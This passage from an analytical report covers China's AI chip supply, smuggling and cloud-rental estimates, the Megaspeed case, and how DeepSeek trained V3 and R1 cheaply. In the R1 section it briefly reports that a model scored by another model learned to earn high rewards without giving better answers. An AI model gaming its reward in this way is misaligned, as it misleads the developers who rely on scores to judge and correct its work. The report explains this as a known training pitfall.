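Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Estimates of its output vary widely. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a report that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs in 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made two to three million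 910B dies for Huawei. A die is the piece of silicon inside a chip. Each 910C needs two, and about a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, so that stock would be enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million 910Cs. With such a stockpile, Huawei could sell far more chips than Chinese factories make.

Chinese chips had contributed little to China's best-known models by the time of V3. Grunewald and Fist count 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware is known. Developers used Chinese chips for only two of them. Uncertainty about how many chips Huawei makes also has little effect on comparisons with American supply. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that even 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, would have provided only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's output.

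### Three estimates of smuggling

In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought there was an even chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring more than 12,500 AI chips into China in 2024. In June 2025, they published a median estimate of 140,000 for that year, eleven times as many, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, though the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%.

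Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and send them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips from server makers and ship some of them to China. For each route, the model multiplies quantities such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sells in a year. Nobody knows these quantities, so they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values from plausible ranges.

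The ranges come mainly from journalists' interviews with smugglers. One broker described an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 offers of banned chips on three Chinese websites. The sellers' claimed stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Some of the offers were probably fake, so Grunewald and Fist treat them mainly as evidence that a black market exists.

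Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much smuggled compute has reached China. The first starts with alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected cases. Its central guess is that investigators and reporters detect a quarter of smuggled compute. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, as Grunewald and Fist did. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second gives 700,000.

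The table uses Epoch AI's conversions into H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | taken from Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

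The medians are fairly close, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because all three estimates depend on the same few newspaper investigations and criminal cases. ChinaTalk also started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of their model. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors charged people at the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI's detection rate is a judgement based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and on the argument that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

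Outsiders can prove very little from documents alone. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 56 chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that had gone to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Those shipments are worth about 0.5% of the value prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

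### Megaspeed's missing chips

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of Epoch AI's list of allegations. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them.

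The other 50,000 are the basis for Epoch AI's entry of about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist in November 2026. The listing bars Megaspeed from American semiconductors, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The department cited only a "significant risk" of diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion took place.

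If Nvidia's later account is right, about two-fifths of the compute on Epoch AI's list was never smuggled. Much of it would count as remote access, since Megaspeed's business was renting chips to Chinese customers. An analyst who adds separate estimates for smuggling and remote access can therefore count the same chips twice.

### The servers that Taiwan did not send to China

Researchers can use trade statistics to estimate smuggling without relying on criminal cases. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 4 December 2026) finds that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China.

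Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to, while China records imports by the country that made them. If a trader sends a Taiwanese server to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The gap between the two countries' figures therefore shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, which is legal for ordinary servers. The ratio between the figures doesn't prove much either, because any indirect trade looks large next to very small direct shipments.

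The customs category includes ordinary servers, so the argument depends on price. For the trade through Malaysia and Indonesia, Nanos and colleagues divide value by number of units and get $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. This fits a standard AI server with eight H100s, which costs $400,000 at the price in the 2,400-chip order that Grunewald and Fist describe. Ordinary servers are far cheaper. H20s don't fit either, since Epoch AI's figures imply about $12,000 per chip, or less than $100,000 for the eight chips in a server.

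Another innocent explanation, that the servers contained legally sold Nvidia H200s, is harder to dismiss. The US began allowing H200 sales to China in December 2025, and the average price of the servers jumped in 2026. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered China by November 2026. That is enough for 5,000 eight-chip servers, worth about $2 billion at $400,000 each. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, so even if it included every licensed H200, more than four-fifths of its value would remain unexplained.

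An Epoch AI check of trade data supports the same conclusion. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have a motive to hide the destination when goods leave Malaysia but less reason to lie when they reach China, where selling these chips is legal.

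The trade data are therefore good evidence that billions of dollars' worth of restricted servers reached China, but they don't establish SemiAnalysis's larger claim that the restricted Nvidia chips in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, first published that figure in November and said it left out chips designed to comply with the rules. According to Grunewald, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would need over 100 megawatts. At about that rate, $11 billion of servers would need around 450 megawatts, less than a third of SemiAnalysis's figure.

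The rest could have arrived in earlier years or by other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but the evidence for this is in a database that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. By the same conversion, 1.5 gigawatts could power up to 1.2 million chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 is 466,000.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips abroad legally if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China. A November 2026 rule tightened these conditions. Before then, nobody had to report such rentals, and when ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, it got no answer.

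ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents comes from another Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation adds up ranges for known projects, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. It then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered projects.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only upper and lower limits for the amount Chinese companies rent. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Subtracting what American laboratories rent leaves an upper limit of about 9 million for Chinese companies. The lower limit is 670,000, less than a thirteenth as much.

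The US government seems to have known little more. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security could have attached conditions to exported chips but historically had not. It also has few powers over data centres inside the United States, where a sale to a Chinese company's American subsidiary is not an export. In August 2026 the bureau was still mapping Chinese companies' chip rentals overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

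ChinaTalk says Chinese developers probably cannot use much of this compute for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is doubtful, since during training the chips exchange data mostly with other chips in the same data centre, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and collect results. Legal limits on moving Chinese data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

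A companion article in ChinaTalk worked from demand, estimating how much compute China would need for all the AI it trains and uses. Its author worked separately and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Such close agreement is partly luck, because the largest item for running models in the second estimate assumes that Chinese businesses use AI through paid interfaces about 40% as much as American ones, and companies in neither country disclose much about this.

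### DeepSeek's own chips

There is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's design choices suit chips with slow links to each other, which is the main way the H800 differs from the H100. DeepSeek would have had less reason to make those choices if it had trained on H100s. CSIS adds that this does not rule out H100s elsewhere in the company. It says DeepSeek would have a motive to hide them, because disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of American law.

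The allegations mostly concern DeepSeek's other chips or its later models. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China alleged that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were under export restrictions by then. H800s and H20s bought while they were legal would also fit that description, so the allegation could be true even if DeepSeek never used a smuggled chip. Quartz reported that American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through intermediaries. CSIS noted that some Chinese media claimed DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. However, DeepSeek's later paper lists 512 H800s, and Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used H800s it acquired lawfully.

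Later claims involve Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling seemed far-fetched. In November 2026, Patel and colleagues wrote that Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips and that Nvidia knew it. They did not say whether the laboratories owned the chips or rented them abroad, which would usually have been legal.

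Nvidia's denials deserve some scepticism. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. An opinion article in CyberScoop contrasts his statement with the fact that prosecutors charged six men within three weeks in 2026. But even if the Blackwell claims are true, they are irrelevant to how many chips DeepSeek needed for V3, because it released V3 in the same month that Blackwell chips first went on sale.

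### What would a complete count change?

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how much compute China would lose if the United States closed these channels. Rhodium compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It expects the American advantage in 2027 to be 6-fold under existing practice, or 12-fold if the US government enforced rules against smuggling and remote access and withdrew the licences for H200 sales.

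If American compute stays about the same, a doubling of the ratio means that Chinese companies' compute halves. So a count for 2027 that omitted smuggled chips, rented chips and licensed H200s would show half the compute that Rhodium expects China to have. ChinaTalk's figures for April 2026 imply a similar undercount, because legal purchases and domestic chips make up only 48% of its total.

Estimates that assume no smuggling can differ greatly from Rhodium's. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington calculated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. This figure covers one year's new chips under a hypothetical policy, whereas Rhodium's covers all the compute each side can use. Anyone who mistook IFP's figure for China's actual position would greatly underestimate Chinese developers.

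Even so, missing half of China's compute would add little to the expected lag. If compute and methods together improve 13.8-fold a year, as in the estimates CSIS cites, a 6-fold disadvantage delays an equally skilled developer by about eight months and a 12-fold one by about eleven, a difference of about three months. The forecasts of 2023 and 2024 put China two years or more behind, but V3 arrived within ten months of a comparable American model even on the least favourable measure. Miscounting alone could explain that difference of more than a year only if analysts had missed more than nine-tenths of China's chips.

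## Why did so little training compute go so far?

V3 took about a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and did better on most benchmarks, mainly because its design uses few parameters for each token. Its efficiency was roughly in line with the fall in training costs since GPT-4. R1 gained a lot from little extra training, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and V3 was a strong model to start from. DeepSeek also built on ideas that other companies had published. V3 probably learned something from text written by OpenAI's models, but there is little public evidence that this explains much of its quality or R1's.

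These causes overlap, so their effects can't simply be multiplied. The general fall in costs comes from many companies' design improvements, including V3's.

### A large model that uses few parameters at a time

In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. Each expert layer in V3 instead contains 256 smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them. V3 scores each expert using the list of numbers that represents the token, then adds up the outputs of the eight highest-scoring experts, giving more weight to higher scores. One further expert processes every token. Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size.

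The real saving is smaller, because a dense model of that size would probably be better than V3. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use a fairer measure, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute of the older design ÷ compute of an equally good model with the new design

Researchers who compared the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B and V3 estimated that V3's mixture-of-experts design made training about 11 times more efficient, but they warn that the models also differ in other methods and in the chips used. They trust an earlier experiment more, in which the Switch Transformer, also a mixture-of-experts model, trained about seven times faster than a dense model with the same arithmetic per token. A 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model matched Meta's dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5 times. If V3's gain from the design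 was between 2.5 and 7 times, other differences account for a further factor of 1.4 to 4 in its tenfold advantage over Llama 3.1 405B. These may include better training data, but neither company has published enough to tell.

V3 also looks more efficient when compared with Llama 3.1 405B than with a smaller dense model. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a dense 72-billion-parameter model needs only 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as V3.

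A mixture-of-experts model works badly if it sends most tokens to a few experts, because the chips that hold them are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen after each training step, and underused ones slightly more likely. This adjustment affected only which experts the model chose.

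Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic a model requires, but not the memory. At one byte per parameter, V3 needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sanderson and colleagues therefore class the design as an improvement that helps mainly in large training runs, above about 10^23 FLOP. V3's run used more than thirty times that much compute. DeepSeek had few chips compared with its American competitors, but enough to benefit from this design.

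### Less memory and faster arithmetic

V3's two other well-known features did less to reduce its training compute. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, saves memory when the model generates text. To relate a new token to earlier ones, a model stores vectors called keys and values for each earlier token. This key-value cache takes up much of a chip's memory in long texts. V3 multiplies each token's vector by a matrix that shrinks it, stores the shorter vector with a little information about position, and uses other matrices to recover the keys and values.

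Zhao and colleagues report that the cache takes 70 kilobytes per token in V3 and 516 in Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 9 gigabytes instead of 66. V3's smaller cache requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated that when V3 generates text, attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model after about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek's experiments with V2 also suggested that the method produces better models than other ways of shrinking the cache, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust the results.

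V3 also learned to predict the token after the next one. These extra predictions are right 80 to 90% of the time, and using them lets the model generate text about 1.8 times faster. Faster and cheaper generation helped with R1, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate millions of long answers.

8-bit arithmetic leaves the number of operations unchanged but lets a chip do more of them per second. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so one very large number in a group can force the software to round the others crudely. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time, so that an outlier affected the rounding only in its own group. The H800 also rounds too much when it adds up many 8-bit products, and in a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the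 running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products.

DeepSeek tested its full 8-bit training method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit arithmetic. The H800 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but V3's chips did only about as many operations per second as Llama's, or at most a sixth more with attention included, largely because training V3 requires moving so much data.

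### Working around slow links

DeepSeek's engineers found that moving data between V3's experts, which are spread across 64 chips in eight machines, took about as long as the calculations. If the chips had waited for every transfer, they would have been idle about half the time.

The engineers reduced the traffic in two ways. They split each layer's experts into eight groups, one per machine, and let each token visit at most four machines. A token crosses the network between machines once for each machine it visits, so this limit cut the maximum number of trips from eight to four. Faster links inside each machine then pass the token on to the right chips. The engineers also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the data on the outward trip.

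DeepSeek's engineers hid most of the remaining delay from exchanging data between chips with a scheduling method called DualPipe. It feeds small batches of text through the model from both ends at once, so a chip can calculate for one batch while it exchanges data for another. The engineers also avoided the common technique of splitting single multiplications across several chips, which needs very fast links inside each machine.

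The export rules caused only part of this bottleneck. They led to the H800's slower links inside each machine, which carried the second stage of each token's trip. But the traffic that caused the most trouble ran over the network between machines, and a mixture-of-experts model on H100s would have had the same problem.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

V3 can be compared with the general trend by starting from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but a common outside estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. V3 came out 1.8 years after GPT-4:

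2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 3^1.8 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the same rule. The close agreement is partly luck, because both inputs, the GPT-4 estimate and the annual rate, are uncertain. If the GPT-4 estimate is wrong by a factor of two, so is the result, and the result depends even more on the annual rate.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Basis | Compute for GPT-4's level in December 2024 |
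|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | low end in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | high end in *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10-fold | median of direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The range in *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead looks for models that matched an earlier model with less compute than any before them. The savings range from 2-fold to 400-fold, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable because there are so few cases.

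*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a deeper problem with projecting any constant rate of progress. At the amounts of compute used in 2023, it attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training text. Both changes came before GPT-4, so a long-run average that depends so heavily on them is weak evidence about progress between 2023 and 2024.

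V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, so the example understates DeepSeek's progress. If V3 had been only as good as GPT-4, the implied fall in compute would be 2.8-fold a year. But a model like V3 could have matched GPT-4 with less compute than V3 used. The implied rate is 4.1-fold if half would have been enough, and 6.1-fold if a quarter would have been. V3 was therefore probably somewhat ahead of the central estimate but not far outside the published range.

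The trend explains only a small part of the gap with a more recent model, Llama 3.1 405B, which used about ten times as much compute as V3. Llama was five months old when V3 came out, and a threefold annual fall would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 in that time. The most likely explanation for the rest is that Llama was inefficient for its date. The trend describes what the best methods make possible, and Meta had left out some known improvements, including mixture-of-experts.

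### Amodei's cost curve

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known argument that V3 was unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given quality fell about fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues' estimate is consistent with this. They put progress in algorithms at threefold a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a 1.3-fold annual improvement in chip performance per dollar, which together make 3.9-fold.

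Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". At the rate he estimated costs were falling, an equally good model should have cost three or four times less. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, so a model of V3's quality could cost about eight times less than Sonnet and still be on trend. He concluded that V3 was on trend at best, and that the real news was which country had first achieved the expected savings.

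The conclusion depends heavily on the factor of two. At its reported cost of $5.6 million, V3 was eight times cheaper than Sonnet only if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $25 million, V3 was only 4.5 times cheaper and therefore behind Amodei's trend. But V3 scored higher than Sonnet on 15 of the 21 measures in DeepSeek's full comparison. If the two were equally good overall, V3 only had to be three or four times cheaper, and it was ahead of the trend even if Sonnet cost $25 million. Amodei had a reason to rate Sonnet higher, since it was much better at practical programming. However, he was assessing a competitor while arguing for stricter export controls, and he did not publish Sonnet's exact cost.

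Dario Amodei called R1 less interesting than V3 and essentially a replication of o1. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a commenter objected that he had played down R1-Zero, the model DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. The commenter cited the team behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, which considered R1-Zero much more important than R1. Whether Amodei was fair to R1-Zero depends on what American laboratories already knew, which they had not published.

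In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American laboratories in efficiency, which supports Amodei's main point. If efficiency triples each year, those laboratories could have trained a model like V3 with a little under 60% of the compute DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's low cost surprised people partly because American companies did not publish what their own newest methods could do.

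### How R1 learned to reason

R1's reinforcement learning uses a method called group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek researchers had published earlier. The training repeats four steps:

1. Sample. The model receives a question and writes 16 different answers, each with its reasoning.
2. Score. For a mathematics problem, a program checks whether the final answer is correct. For a programming problem, it runs the code on test cases. It also rewards answers that put the reasoning in the required place.
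3. Compare. The program calculates how much better or worse each answer scored than the others in its group.
4. Adjust. The training software changes the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the better answers and less likely to write the worse ones.

The comparison uses a simple formula:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

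Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question. The software limits how much a single step can change the model and penalises it for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

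*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. DeepSeek had given the model no worked examples of reasoning. Its answers became longer as training went on, and words such as "wait" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

The method saves compute because it needs no second model to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The standard alternative, proximal policy optimisation, trains such a model, usually about as large as the main one. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter model, proximal policy optimisation did almost as well after careful tuning but much worse with its usual settings. The new method therefore saves memory, computing time and tuning effort rather than improving the result.

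Simple scoring rules also helped. DeepSeek found that when another model did the scoring, the trained model could learn to earn high scores without giving better answers. This is why the method works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. For writing and general conversation, DeepSeek still needed human judgements and scoring models, and it used those rewards only for the last 400 steps of R1's training.

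### Why a follower could do it cheaply

Reinforcement learning took DeepSeek little compute because V3's base model could already solve some hard problems. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it 1% of the time has a 15% chance, so most sets of 16 attempts give it no correct answer to learn from. In early trials, DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement on AIME from models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but it succeeded with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion.

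The other reason was timing. Amodei explained that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that this early on, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brings huge gains. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on this stage at chip rental prices, and OpenAI had not had time to spend enough to pull far ahead. Amodei called this a "crossover point", when several companies with a strong base model could produce good reasoning models. He expected it to end soon, as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

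In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated R1's total training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guessed that o1's was about 4 × 10^25, assuming OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o. Nearly all of that difference would come from the base models. Because the o1 figure is speculative, it is weak evidence that DeepSeek was ten times as efficient as OpenAI.

### Copying what others had published

Most of V3's basic parts came from other researchers. Google researchers had developed the Transformer and done much of the work on mixture-of-experts, and DeepSeek credits others with the idea of predicting several tokens at once. DeepSeek's own contributions were multi-head latent attention, a finer division into experts, a way to balance the load among them without a large penalty, and the engineering that made all this run on H800s.

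DeepSeek had less to copy with reasoning models, since OpenAI had shown that the approach worked but not how to do it. DeepSeek reports that it also tried scoring each step of an answer separately and searching through possible answers as game-playing programs do, and that neither worked well enough at scale. Still, knowing that something is possible saves a follower a lot of wasted effort. Epoch AI's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to its accuracy within seven months, with perhaps half the compute and only a general description of how it worked.

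### Did DeepSeek train on American models' answers?

In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but it did not publish the evidence at the time. Amodei took no position on such reports in his essay. This kind of distillation could have affected V3 and R1 differently. Later accusations concern other models.

DeepSeek described the pre-training data for V3's base model in September 2025, in the supplement to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The company said the data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pre-training. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The statement doesn't cover the examples used to turn the base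 model into an assistant, only some of which came from an early version of R1.

For R1, copying OpenAI's reasoning would have been difficult. OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but not its full chain of reasoning, and the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the preview of o1. R1-Zero, which was trained without any worked examples, scored 77.9% on AIME, two points below the finished R1. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 came out, and reports that it then scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version. These results come from DeepSeek, but anyone with enough chips can repeat the Qwen experiment. The results make it unlikely that R1's mathematical ability depended on o1's answers, though older OpenAI models could still have improved its base model or its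 writing.

About a year after R1's release, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude's outputs. It alleged at least 10 million exchanges in MiniMax's case, which would be 100 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. Even if the accusation is correct, it doesn't show how DeepSeek trained V3 or R1. Other people have compared the words and phrases that models tend to use, and the results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give this evidence, partly because some people suspect Anthropic of training on DeepSeek's data.

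### Can distillation make up for a tenfold gap?

Distillation can save a lot of compute. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model once with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and once with about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its own models during R1's development.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
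| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Examples from DeepSeek's models | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The examples totaled about 4 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of V3's pre-training text. The student model did much better than it had with its own reinforcement learning, but it scored below R1 on all four benchmarks.

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether such methods could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Epoch AI considered three ways the poorer companies could catch up, and asked whether each one helps them more than it helps the leaders.

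It did not predict that they would invent better methods faster than the leaders. The leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences. Published methods help both sides, because the leaders can read DeepSeek's papers too. A lab that copies a method also needs perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime.

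Distillation favours the follower. Epoch AI guessed that it could narrow a tenfold gap severalfold but would probably not close it. It based this partly on OpenAI's "mini" models and partly on Olmo 3, which used distillation and outperformed comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens. The evidence is thin, as Epoch AI admits. Savings in tokens or parameters don't convert directly into savings in compute, and distilled models may do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Leading companies can also keep their best models private, and a follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to do well on a wide range of tasks.

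Even a partial saving in compute would shorten the lag. By the rough formula based on the rates CSIS cites, narrowing a tenfold compute gap to a threefold one cuts the expected lag from ten or eleven months to five, which is close to the average Epoch AI measured in early 2026.

### Did scarcity force the efficiency?

After R1's release, some people argued that the export controls had backfired by forcing DeepSeek to become efficient. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes and rejects this argument. Some evidence supports it, though. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek's network could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview quoted by Sanderson and colleagues that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the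 problem". Several of V3's design choices also make the most sense on chips with slow links.

Amodei denied that export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because he thought the company did not have far fewer resources than American ones. He based this on a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he acknowledged might be wrong. The report probably overstated DeepSeek's resources.

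A stronger argument against the claim is that the largest saving, from mixture-of-experts, had little to do with the restrictions. The design reduces arithmetic, and the H800 was about as fast at arithmetic as the H100. It also increases traffic between chips, so a developer whose only problem was slow links would have had a reason to avoid it. DeepSeek's engineers were already saving money in 2021, before the controls, when they built a cluster of A100s for half the price of Nvidia's standard version.

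The export controls probably shaped DeepSeek's work on communication between chips. But much of that work recovered speed that the H800 had lost, so it gave DeepSeek little advantage over a company with H100s. A company with more chips could use the same methods to train a larger model, and Amodei expected American companies to do so.

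## What did the stock market conclude, and was it right?

On Monday 27 January 2025, investors sold shares in the companies that supply AI data centres because they thought cheap models like DeepSeek's would reduce demand for chips. Demand rose instead, and Nvidia's shares passed their price before the sell-off within a year. By spring 2026, its quarterly revenue had nearly doubled.

### What fell and what rose

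Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to The Edge Singapore's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*. Some outlets reported $593 billion. Sources agree that the share price fell by about $24.20, so the difference probably comes from the number of shares. With 24.5 billion shares the loss is $593 billion, and with 24.34 billion it is $589 billion. The share count changes as Nvidia buys back and issues shares, and data providers don't all use the same count.

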